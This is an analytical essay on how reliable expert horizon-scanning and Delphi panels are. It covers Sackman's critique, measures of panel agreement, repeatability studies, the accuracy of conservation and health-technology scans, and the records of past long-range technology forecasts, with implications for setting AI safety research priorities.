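The evidence is better for asking people to nominate issues alone. O'Brien describes three brainstorming studies in which pooling the ideas of people working separately gave better results than putting them in a room together. Some other brainstorming experiments were inconclusive. In a study by Van de Ven, Delphi groups produced more and better ideas than face-to-face groups.

In another experiment in OBrien's review, Nutt asked groups of experts and groups of consumers to write health plans. The experts' plans were of considerably higher quality, but the consumers' plans were more innovative, and the experts found them unacceptable. An expert panel may likewise reject unfamiliar nominations, which is a problem if the workshop is meant to find what experts have missed.

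### Sackman's attack and the replies

Sackman's report became the basis of a book in 1975 and remains the harshest criticism of the Delphi method. He reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires, such as defined samples and evidence of reliability. He thought Delphi failed nearly all of them and recommended that governments and companies stop using it until someone had validated it.

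Part of Sackman's case was that expertise made little difference. He cited a study for Bell Canada in which Bedford put the same questions about future communications services to 26 experts and 25 housewives and found remarkably few differences. Sackman had also asked his own graduate students to guess the order in which a list of advances in automation would arrive. Their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with those of an expert panel. He admitted that this was an informal classroom exercise and that the students had the advantage of answering about six years after the panel.

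Sackman also thought Delphi encouraged snap judgements. When he took part in a study, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. The organiser had told participants to expect about an hour. Horizon scans do better in the later stages, but in the first scoring a panellist with 88 issues to score may not spend much longer on each than he did.

His most important argument was that once people have seen the median, they have effectively seen the "correct" answer, and they move towards it without learning anything. He compared this to an experiment published by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif in 1936. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, and their answers differed when they were alone. In groups of two or three, they heard each other's answers and soon settled on a shared figure, even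 though the light had not moved.

Sackman also gives an example from the 1930s, when McGregor asked 246 people to predict how many members the US Communist Party would have the following year. With no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1 million. A separate group of 376 people saw the correct figures for previous years, and the middle half of their answers ran from 33,000 to 38,000. McGregor then gave the original 246 people figures that were five times too large, and the middle half of their answers ran from 160,000 to 180,000.

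The misled group agreed at least as closely as the correctly informed group did. The top of its range was about 13% above the bottom, compared with 15% for the other group. Anyone who judged the two answers by level of agreement would have trusted the wrong one slightly more.

Dalkey had noticed a milder version of this in his own data. In the first round, wider disagreement usually went with larger errors, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy. After feedback, the answers moved much closer together but became only a little more accurate, so the same amount of disagreement went with a larger error than before. He concluded that the panels had converged too much, and he suggested telling people only where they stood in the group, without showing them the median.

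Delphi's supporters responded angrily, and one journal devoted an entire issue to the replies. OBrien quotes Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, calling Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that came almost entirely from misconception. Helmer accepted that many other criticisms were justified, called for more research, and claimed only a slight advantage for Delphi. Another defender, Twiss, said that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but conceded that publication by RAND gave them some credence.

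Sackman overreached in places. He told everyone to stop using Delphi, though by his own account he had suggested but not proved that most of its results were unreliable. The later comparisons with meetings also mostly favour Delphi. But his complaint about consensus still seems right, and it applies to any workshop that reports close agreement in its final vote as a sign of quality.

### Measuring agreement within a panel

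Researchers often report how far a panel agreed by using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement about the order) to 1 (everyone gives the same ranking). The formula, when there are no ties, is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of scorers and n is the number of items. To find S, add up the ranks that each item received, subtract the average total from each item's total, square the differences and add them together. Suppose three people rank four research topics.

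| | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Topic D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Scorer 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Scorer 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so the differences are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5. Their squares are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, which gives S = 35. Then W = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 420 / 540 = 0.78. Three people ranking at random would get 0.33 on average, so W from a very small panel always slightly overstates agreement. With 25 people, the random average is 0.04.

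Much of the strong agreement suggested by a W of 0.78 comes from topic D, which everyone put last. Without D, the totals are 4, 6 and 8, S is 8, and W falls to 0.44. A scan's longlist of 80 or 90 items will usually include some that nobody wants. A panel can get a high W by agreeing on those while disagreeing about which items belong in the top ten, the only part a funder will read.

W also can't show whether another panel would agree. A second panel's three members might rank the topics (4,3,2,1), (4,2,3,1) and (3,4,2,1). These rankings are the reverse of the first panel's, so W is again 0.78. Each panel could truthfully report strong internal agreement, but one would tell the funder to start with A and the other with D. If the funder combined all six rankings, every topic would have a total of 15 and W would be zero.

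Two such panels are an extreme case. In a milder one, one panel could come mostly from AI companies and the other mostly from civil society groups, and each might converge on its own priorities.

### When a second panel gets the same question

Dalkey measured repeatability by drawing pairs of groups at random from his pool of students and comparing their median answers to 20 questions. The larger the groups, the more closely their answers matched. On this evidence, a big exercise such as the Delphi on AI risks, with more than 270 experts, should be more repeatable than a workshop of 25. But Dalkey drew both groups in each pair from the same pool, and he pointed out that people who set up small advisory groups probably never choose them at random from everyone qualified. Two large panels that recruit from different networks could still disagree.

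Sackman wrote that nobody had repeated a Delphi study later with an independent panel, but OBrien's review includes a few attempts to put the same questions to different groups. In one study, 58 senior scientists and science administrators had judged how technology would change American values. Welty gave the same questions to 192 engineering students and, in another study, to 43 sociology students. Neither group's answers differed significantly from the experts'. Burks found no significant difference between sociologists and other adults on the future of the family, and Snell found that experts and non-experts chose almost identical goals for community education.

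Finding no significant difference between the engineering students' answers and the senior scientists' doesn't show that the two groups agreed, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. If they did agree, that would suggest the results are repeatable, but the answers may have come from assumptions that most educated people shared at the time and not from anything the scientists knew. A funder could then get a repeatable list without experts, and would have no reason to think that the experts' list was more accurate.

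The most careful tests come from medicine. In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and UCLA developed a way for panels of doctors to decide when an operation is appropriate. Each panellist rates a long list of patient descriptions from 1 (should not have the operation) to 9 (should have it). According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, an operation counts as appropriate if the median rating is between 7 and 9 and the panellists don't seriously disagree. One definition of serious disagreement is at least one rating in the bottom third of the scale and at least one in the top third.

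Researchers usually report agreement between such panels as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If p is the share of items on which two panels agree and c is the share expected by chance, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). Kappa is 0 when the panels agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree on every item.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference for horizon scans, because raw agreement can make two rather different lists look almost the same. Suppose two panels each pick ten items from the same longlist of 80, and four items appear on both lists. The panels agree on those four and on the 64 that neither chose, which is 68 of 80 items, or 85%. But two panels picking at random would agree on about 78% of items, mainly because both would reject most of the list. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 using unrounded figures.

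Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the medical method three times in parallel, with separate nine-member panels. They tested it on hysterectomy and on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Researchers have also compared panels that worked entirely by post with panels that met in person. Kappa between the two kinds of panel was 0.57 for identifying unnecessary coronary revascularisations and 0.70 for unnecessary hysterectomies. It was 0.76 for identifying patients who needed coronary revascularisation and might go without it. Postal and in-person panels agreed about as well as separate in-person panels did with each other. Only three of 636 hysterectomy cases were judged inappropriate under one method and appropriate under the other.

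Kappas between 0.57 and 0.76 would mean that the two imaginary scanning panels shared about six to eight of their ten items, which would be a respectable result. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of the medical method and reached the favourable conclusion in their title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. The postal comparison also suggests that the meeting, usually the expensive part, may not improve repeatability much.

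An AI safety workshop would probably do worse than the medical panels, though. Doctors rate specific patients of a kind they have treated, for operations that have years of recorded results. The medical panels also all rated the same list. In a horizon scan, each panel builds its own longlist, and two panels can't agree on an issue that only one of them nominated. A test that gives both panels the same 80 issues leaves out the building of the longlist, which may be the least repeatable part of the exercise.

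It also matters which items the panels agree on. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* had three panels score 2,894 patient descriptions, then matched the descriptions to the records of 1,020 real operations. Only 259 descriptions covered all the operations. Agreement on the other 2,635 would have raised the panels' apparent repeatability without affecting the verdict on any of the operations. Similarly, two AI safety panels could look consistent because they agree about dozens of topics that no funder would have supported.

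Some researchers now plan from the start to compare two panels. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth* is a protocol for choosing measures of how well health services look after chronically ill young people as they move to adult care. Two panels rate the same measures online over several rounds, and the researchers then check whether the panels endorse the same ones. An organiser of an AI safety scan could do this for roughly the cost of a second panel. Having each panel collect its own nominations would make the test stricter.

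## How often past scans picked what later mattered

Two panels can agree and both be wrong, so a funder also needs to know how often past scans picked topics that later mattered. Few people have checked. The most direct tests are a ten-year review of the first global conservation scan and a study of the UK's early-warning centre for health technology. A third of the conservation topics went on to have widespread effects. The health centre flagged about 70% of the technologies that turned out to matter, but only about one in seven of all the technologies it flagged did matter.

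### The first conservation scan, ten years later

The first conservation scan, in 2009, was prompted by conservationists' failure to anticipate the effects of biofuels, according to Sutherland and Ockendon's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). In 2006 President George Bush announced a biofuels programme in the State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon thought conservationists might have foreseen it if anyone had been looking.

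That first scan published 15 topics. A decade later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, went back to all of them and used three measures:

- They wrote a short review of what had happened on each topic.
- They counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it in the years before and after the scan.
- They ran a Delphi-style scoring exercise on how far its importance had changed.

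| Effects after ten years | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate | 6 | 40% |
| Low | 1 | 7% |
| Not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The five topics with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data.

The panel got 33% of its 15 topics right if only widespread effects count as success, and 73% if moderate effects count too. Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the issues have grown in importance, with exceptions such as changes in denitrifying bacteria. "Almost all" seems generous, since four of the 15 had little or no effect. Because the sample is small, the long-run share of topics with widespread effects could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%, even if these topics were typical of what such panels choose.

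The second measure counts articles, so it tracks attention to a topic rather than its effects. Synthetic meat could get years of newspaper coverage without replacing much farmed meat. Scientists also publish more papers every year, so mentions of a topic can rise even if its share of the literature doesn't. The short reviews and the scoring can correct for these problems, but they depend on the judgement of the people doing them.

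A survey of 12 conservation organisations gives better evidence that the scan was useful. In 2010, more than three-quarters had not heard of the microplastics issue and more than half had not heard of synthetic meat. By 2018, awareness and involvement had risen for most of the 15 topics. The panel had therefore picked several important topics before the organisations that would have to deal with them knew much about them. A list of well-known problems would probably have had a higher success rate, but it would have told these organisations little new.

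### Treating a scan like a medical test

The UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new technologies that might have a large impact on it. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the centre's predictions the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. They compared its predictions of whether each technology would have a significant impact with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of what the impact had been.

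The counts in this table were reconstructed from the published percentages. They reproduce all four percentages and closely match the published margins of error, which would have been different with a much larger or smaller number of technologies.

| | Significant impact | No significant impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 5 (hits) | 31 (false alarms) | 36 |
| Centre predicted no impact | 2 (misses) | 84 (correct rejections) | 86 |
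| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

Four measures come out of the table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of important technologies that the centre flagged: 5 out of 7, or 71%.
- **Specificity** is the share of unimportant technologies that it dismissed: 84 out of 115, or 73%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged technologies that turned out to be important: 5 out of 36, or 14%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of dismissed technologies that turned out to be unimportant: 84 out of 86, or 98%.

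Readers of a published list mostly want to know its positive predictive value, which is the share of listed items that later mattered. Sensitivity, the share of later important issues that the list included, is more useful to readers worried about omissions.

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who dismissed all 122 technologies would have been right about 115 of them, or 94%. By the same measure, the centre was right about only 89, or 73%. But dismissing everything would have missed all seven technologies that mattered, making it useless as a warning service. A fairer comparison is with flagging 36 technologies at random, which would have caught about two of the seven on average and five or more only about 2% of the time, so the centre does seem to have had some skill.

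The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it rests on only seven important technologies, and its 95% interval runs from 36% to 92%. If one of the 84 correct rejections had in fact been important, sensitivity would fall to 63%. Such an error could easily have occurred, because the study relied on expert opinion to decide which technologies were important, and Simpson and colleagues call this an imperfect gold standard. They considered the accuracy acceptable. That seems fair for a service whose alarms lead to a closer look, but less so if each alarm leads to a large expense.

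### Why most of the alarms were false

The centre correctly flagged five of the seven technologies that later mattered (71%) and wrongly flagged 31 of the 115 that didn't (27%). It therefore classified more than 70% of each group correctly, yet 86% of its alarms were false, because only about 6% of the 122 technologies mattered.

If b is the base rate, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

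The next table keeps the centre's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Dismissals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 99% |
| 6% | 14% | 98% |
| 20% | 40% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% | 72% |

Equally skilled panels could therefore produce a list that is almost all false alarms or one that is mostly right, depending on the base rate, which nobody knows for AI safety topics. Suppose five topics on a longlist of 88 will turn out to matter. A panel as good as the health centre would flag about four of those five and about 22 of the others. If it then had to cut the 26 to 15 for publication, it might drop some of the four.

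When the base rate is low, a panel gains more from avoiding false alarms than from catching every important item. If the centre had caught all seven important technologies and still raised 31 false alarms, its positive predictive value would have risen only from 14% to 18%. If it had still caught five but wrongly flagged only 5% of the unimportant ones, the figure would have been about 47%. Horizon scans usually put more weight on catching important items, and encourage people to nominate and defend speculative ideas. That makes sense for finding surprises, but it also puts more wrong items on the list.

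Widespread effects followed for 33% of the conservation panel's topics, compared with 14% for the health centre, but this doesn't show that the conservation panel did better. Its topics had ten years to develop, whereas the health technologies had three to five. The reviewers also defined success differently, and the conservation panel may have started with a higher base rate.

### The misses that nobody counts

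The conservation review covered only the topics that the panel had published. Without data on what happened to the rejected nominations, nobody can work out the base rate, sensitivity or specificity. If a third of the rejected topics also went on to have widespread effects, the panel chose no better than chance.

Organisers could fill in part of the bottom row by keeping the longlist and tracking what happened to the issues they rejected, which would be tedious but not difficult. This still wouldn't reveal issues that nobody nominated. Conservationists missed biofuels for that reason. The health study probably has the same gap, because it tested predictions the centre had made, and those would leave out any technology that nobody there had noticed.

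Comparing a scan with somebody else's list can reveal such misses. In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) studied how accurately the same health centre identified and filtered new drugs by comparing its work with databases kept by the people who used its warnings and by its international collaborators. They counted a drug as likely to matter to patients or the health service if it appeared in one of those databases.

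The comparison's weakness is that it used a list of drugs thought likely to be important, rather than drugs that proved important. The centre and its collaborators may also share blind spots, which the comparison would not reveal. Checking an AI safety scan against another research group's agenda would also miss shared blind spots, and the problem would probably be worse because the field is small and people move between groups.

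Scans for invasive species should be easier to check, because a named species either turns up in a country or doesn't, and someone usually records when. An organiser could list all the species that arrived over ten years and work out what share the panel had named, which is the scan's sensitivity. The organiser would also need to check which of them did damage, since not every species that arrives does. AI safety has some similarly clear events, such as the first time a model breaks into a real company's network, but most of its topics are much vaguer.

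### Scanners who mark their own work

At least five of the nine reviewers in the ten-year conservation review had also helped write the first scan. They knew the topics well, and they reported three that had not emerged, so there is no sign that they hid failures. But many of the judgements were close, and people tend to remember their own vague phrases as meaning something that fits what happened later.

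The conservation organisers now look back each year at the list from ten years earlier, but these reviews are much less systematic. In the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues discuss six of the 15 issues from 2016 and give no outcome for the other nine. The previous year's review of the 2015 list was presented as a summary of issues that the panel had correctly identified as growing. Because both reviews are selective, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

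One of the six issues from 2016 was artificial superintelligence. The 2026 scan describes it as having developed rapidly, but its examples are AI systems that identify species, process images and sounds, and draw maps, none of which requires superintelligence. AI did become important to conservation, and the panel deserves some credit for raising the subject in 2016. But that is an easier test than whether the panel was right about superintelligence, and the review doesn't distinguish the two.

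The scoring was loose in other cases too. The 2014 scan had warned about an emerging fungal disease in snakes. Ten years later, the organisers wrote that it had seemingly not emerged, because scientists still classed it as an emerging infectious disease. They also concluded that adoption of electric vehicles had far exceeded projections. They based this on a projection that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, when 5% of the cars sold that year were electric. But new cars are only a small part of all the cars on the road, so a 5% share of sales doesn't show that the projection was too low.

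Whether a scan looks accurate also depends on when it is checked. The conservation panel raised deep-sea mining in 2012 and again in the 2022 scan, which said that commercial mining might begin in 2023. The 2026 scan reports that it still hasn't started, although the International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts. A reviewer could call this a false alarm, a correct warning about something that has been delayed, or an issue that already mattered because governments were spending years negotiating over it. Choosing a review date and a definition of success before the scan would prevent most of these disagreements. Forecasters already do this when they attach a date and a probability to a precise statement.

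Organisers also tend to publicise their successes. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions that conservation scans spotted microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before the public took notice. This is good evidence that a panel can be early, but three successes from a series that publishes 15 issues a year are weak evidence of how often it is right. The article also notes that a topic from its 2017 predecessor, technology platforms for responding to pandemics, became much more significant with COVID-19. Many of the vaccine candidates came from platforms built for other diseases, so the topic clearly mattered. But the panel had not said when a pandemic would come, so it is hard to tell how much credit it deserves for the timing.

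*Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* assessed which of the questions researchers had since reviewed, rather than which had turned out to matter.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look like a false alarm if people act on it. In the 2016 conservation scan, for example, the panel warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement, whose signatories include Russia, China, the United States and the European Union, took effect in 2021 and ruled this out for at least 16 years. The feared fishing boom didn't happen, but that shouldn't count against the panel.

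It would be just as wrong to credit the panel with the agreement, since diplomats may have been working towards one anyway, for the same reasons that led the panel to choose the issue. The organisers admit that they can't determine whether including an issue in a scan changed what happened to it.

The problem is worse for the health centre, because its main purpose was to help the health service control the spread of new technologies. Simpson and colleagues warn that the centre's alerts may have reduced the impact of some technologies. Suppose five of the 31 technologies counted as false alarms in the reconstructed table would have had a significant impact if nobody had acted. Counting them as hits would raise the positive predictive value from 14% to 28% and the sensitivity from 71% to 83%. Nobody could tell from the outcome data which figures were right.

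A warning that didn't come true should count in a panel's favour only if someone can name the action that prevented the harm, show that it came after the warning, and give some reason to think that the people who acted had read or heard about the warning. If a panel warned of a change in soil bacteria that hasn't happened, and no one did anything to prevent it, the panel has been wrong so far.

For research topics, the bias can instead make a panel look more accurate than it was. If a panel names a line of AI safety research and a funder spends $10 million on it, researchers will publish more papers about it. A reviewer who counts papers ten years later will conclude that the panel foresaw the topic's growth, when the funding may be the only cause.

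### Are scans supposed to be accurate?

Many practitioners would say that scoring past scans on accuracy misunderstands their purpose. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news report on the 2026 scan, says that scanning is meant to improve "preparedness, rather than accuracy". *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also aims to build "societal preparedness".

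Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016) worked on a three-year scanning programme for a group of British government bodies. In *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence*, they argue that weak signals often come with hardly any data, so scanners should describe several plausible futures and look for plans that would work in more than one of them. They give the example of Toronto, whose climate planners intended to plant more trees to replace those that hotter weather would kill, but had not prepared for the extra storms it could also bring or the trees those storms would damage. A scan that raised the possibility of more storms would have improved the plan, even if nobody could predict a particular storm.

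Much of this defence is right. A warning can be worth having even if it is probably wrong, provided that checking it takes little effort and ignoring it could do great harm. The scans are also cheap. According to Sutherland and Ockendon, the conservation series had a budget of £9,000 a year and often spent less, though that presumably leaves out the panellists' time. One early warning about something like biofuels could easily justify the cost of the whole series.

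Scans should still be tested despite this defence, because an organisation can prepare for only a limited number of things. A panel that publishes 15 of about 90 issues is claiming that those 15 deserve more attention than the rest. That claim is wrong if the rejected issues turn out to matter just as often.

The organisers also make claims about likelihood. Sutherland and Ockendon say that a good issue needs a realistic chance of becoming significant. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (2010), the published version of the 2009 exercise, says that scanning identifies issues early enough for people to do research that informs policy. A reviewer could check both claims by counting how many issues became significant and finding out whether any research arrived in time to inform policy.

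Researchers could also test preparedness by comparing organisations that used a scan with similar ones that didn't, and checking which had plans in place when an issue arrived. The survey of 12 conservation organisations was a step in this direction, but it had no comparison group. Awareness of microplastics would have risen between 2010 and 2018 even without a published scan, because by then the news was covering the subject widely.

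Some foresight professionals seem to agree that testing matters. In *Looking back from the horizon*, the consultancy Firetail revisits two of its own old reports. It accepts that foresight isn't about perfect prediction, but says that without such reviews foresight is "a trade with no feedback", where people can practise for years without learning whether they are any good. Garnett and colleagues list the lack of meaningful evaluation among the reasons governments have struggled to use scanning in policymaking.

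How accurate a scan needs to be depends on what the funder does with the list. The health centre raised about 7.2 alarms for every hit. If following up each alarm had cost £10,000, each hit would have cost £72,000, which is very little if it helps a health service avoid an expensive surprise. With a £1 million research programme for each alarm, each hit would have cost £7.2 million. That might still be worthwhile in AI safety, where a single success could be worth far more, but the funder would need to know roughly how many of the panel's choices were likely to be wrong.

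## How accurate long-range forecasts of technology and AI have been

When a panel shortlists something like "AI agents that run whole companies", it is guessing what the technology will do and roughly when. Researchers have checked several large collections of older guesses of this kind. The hit rates they found range from 14% to 89%, largely because they counted success in different ways. For AI, the best recent test is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both specialists and skilled general forecasters expected much less progress than occurred over the next three years.

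### Japan's surveys, decades later

Japan's national Delphi surveys provide the longest record. Experts were predicting developments up to 30 years ahead, and around 2009 twelve panels went back over the first five surveys, which appeared between 1971 and 1992 and contained 4,320 topics. About 70% had come true at least in part, according to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

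The scoring was generous. A topic counted as partly realised if some of it had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view. The panels also didn't compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to establish. A technology that experts predicted for 1985 but that arrived in 2008 therefore counted as a success.

The results look much worse without the partial successes. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position about twenty years after each survey:

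| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't prove the experts got worse at forecasting. Later surveys included more fundamental science, which may take longer to produce results, and the judges changed too. The choice of topics may also have affected the percentages. An early check by NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, covered only 530 of the 644 topics from 1971, including those that experts had expected to be realized before 1991.

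Individual forecasts erred in both directions. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Just after they answered, in February 1997, scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide a far-sighted minority. Experts were too optimistic about a treatment to stop cancer from spreading, and its expected date moved later with each new survey.

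In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30% of the failed topics failed at least partly because another technology replaced them. Experts had expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. They correctly predicted that people would want to send data around the world, but not which technology they would use. An AI safety panel could similarly foresee the need to check what a model is planning, but back a method that something better soon replaces.

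### Four more sets of old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using eight judges who rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". An item passed if its average rating was at least "Okay". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The business use of computers rated very well, but human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives did not.

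Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each item was very likely to succeed before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. If this means they expected at least 90 of the 100 items to come true, they were very overconfident. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, that they only thought most items had a good chance. This reading is hard to defend because they also published a separate list of "less likely" innovations, and apparently thought some of those had a chance as high as 83%.

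*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. They could count a tested prototype anywhere in the world, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

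Most of the other evidence comes from a group of American analysts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared about 300 forecasts by method, horizon and seven other attributes. A 2012 extension brought the total to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The funder Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead, to help it find long-term causes to support. That study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects.

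| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo | Up to 4,320 | Up to 30 years | At least partly true by about 2009 | About 70% |
| Muehlhauser, on Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Technology exists, with part marks | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1–10 years | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
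| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 years or more | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% |

### Why an average would mean nothing

The studies measured different things, so averaging the last column would not show that experts are right about half the time. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, usually counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000, that window ran from 1997 to 2003. If the technology arrived in 1993, the forecast would be a failure under their rule but a success under Kott and Perconti's. If it arrived in 2008, only the Japanese panels would call the forecast a success.

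The hit rate for one set of forecasts can vary with the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti got 76% by averaging the scores, 81% by counting every statement that scored at least half, and 89% by counting every statement that pointed to a promising direction for research. The last rule is the closest to what a research funder wants, but also the easiest to meet. A field can stay promising for 30 years without producing anything, and governments may keep investing in it partly because of forecasts like these.

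The studies also left out many forecasts. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements, naval and air technology, and anything too secret to check. Mullins found enough evidence to score only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The unscored forecasts could change that rate considerably, to 20% if they all failed or 63% if they all succeeded. The true rate is probably much closer to 35% than to either extreme.

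Even some forecasts that survived the screening were worded so vaguely that the analysts had to guess what they meant. In 1964 a RAND study predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. That could mean one vaccine against everything, or ordinary vaccines for most people, which was already well under way. The study also predicted that soldiers would have light, rocket-type weapons by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942.

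These hit rates are also not adjusted for difficulty. Luu, who scored the predictions of well-known futurists and mostly found poor records, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan earned that score largely by betting against other people's rash predictions, which is sensible but doesn't help anyone anticipate new technology. Karnofsky judges futurists more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He and Luu can reach different verdicts because there is no agreed standard for a good record.

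*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven problems, including most of these. It also includes missing probabilities and weak incentives, since hardly any of the original forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser had hoped the record of past forecasts would guide grantmaking, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from it. That seems right about the overall accuracy rates, though a few comparisons within studies are still useful.

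Like the ten-year conservation review, Kott and Perconti's study did not account for omissions, in this case important technologies that its five sources had failed to mention. They call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work.

### Experts against trend lines

A funder choosing between an expert panel and a spreadsheet might look at how each method did in Mullins:

| Method | Forecasts | Hit rate |
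|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Almost all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, an early Delphi exercise that Olaf Helmer ran with Theodore Gordon, so the comparison is largely between that study and three reports that used numerical trends. Those reports covered matters such as the growth of cities, which changes slowly and can be projected from a long series of figures, while RAND's panels were guessing about much less familiar developments.

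The report also says that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but its own figures don't support this. It estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, while the experts' success rate was 17% after the analysts removed outliers. The analysts tested whether any method was clearly worse than guessing. None was, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than chance. Muehlhauser also didn't find the random-guess benchmark convincing.

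Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when, but the claim about experts now looks doubtful. In their data, experts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods did best on dates. In the later figures from Mullins, only 19 of the 61 expert forecasts had come true at any date, against 52 of the 80 from numerical trends, although the RAND study may have asked harder questions. If the claim about experts were right, a horizon-scanning panel could be trusted to pick topics, with someone else working out the timing.

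Kott and Perconti describe a small Delphi study of mental health care that had a more encouraging result. In 1981 its forecasters said that nine scenarios would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Coin flips would do that well only about 5% of the time. The study's yes-or-no design is good because it tests predictions about what won't happen as well as what will.

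In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field. Predictions about a technology's effects, which are mostly what AI safety panels make, did significantly worse than predictions of the technology itself.

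A forecast's subject seems to affect its accuracy more consistently. Albright's judges found about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but less than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about information technologies scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found better accuracy for computers and robots. Albright suggested that computing and communications were easier to forecast because steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in 1967. This is encouraging for forecasts of computing power, but less so for forecasts of what a model will be able to do with that power or how it will behave.

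### The case against one-off panels

Two US defence bodies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how to get earlier warning of disruptive technologies. The resulting report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), mainly argues for replacing occasional forecasting exercises with a system that runs continuously.

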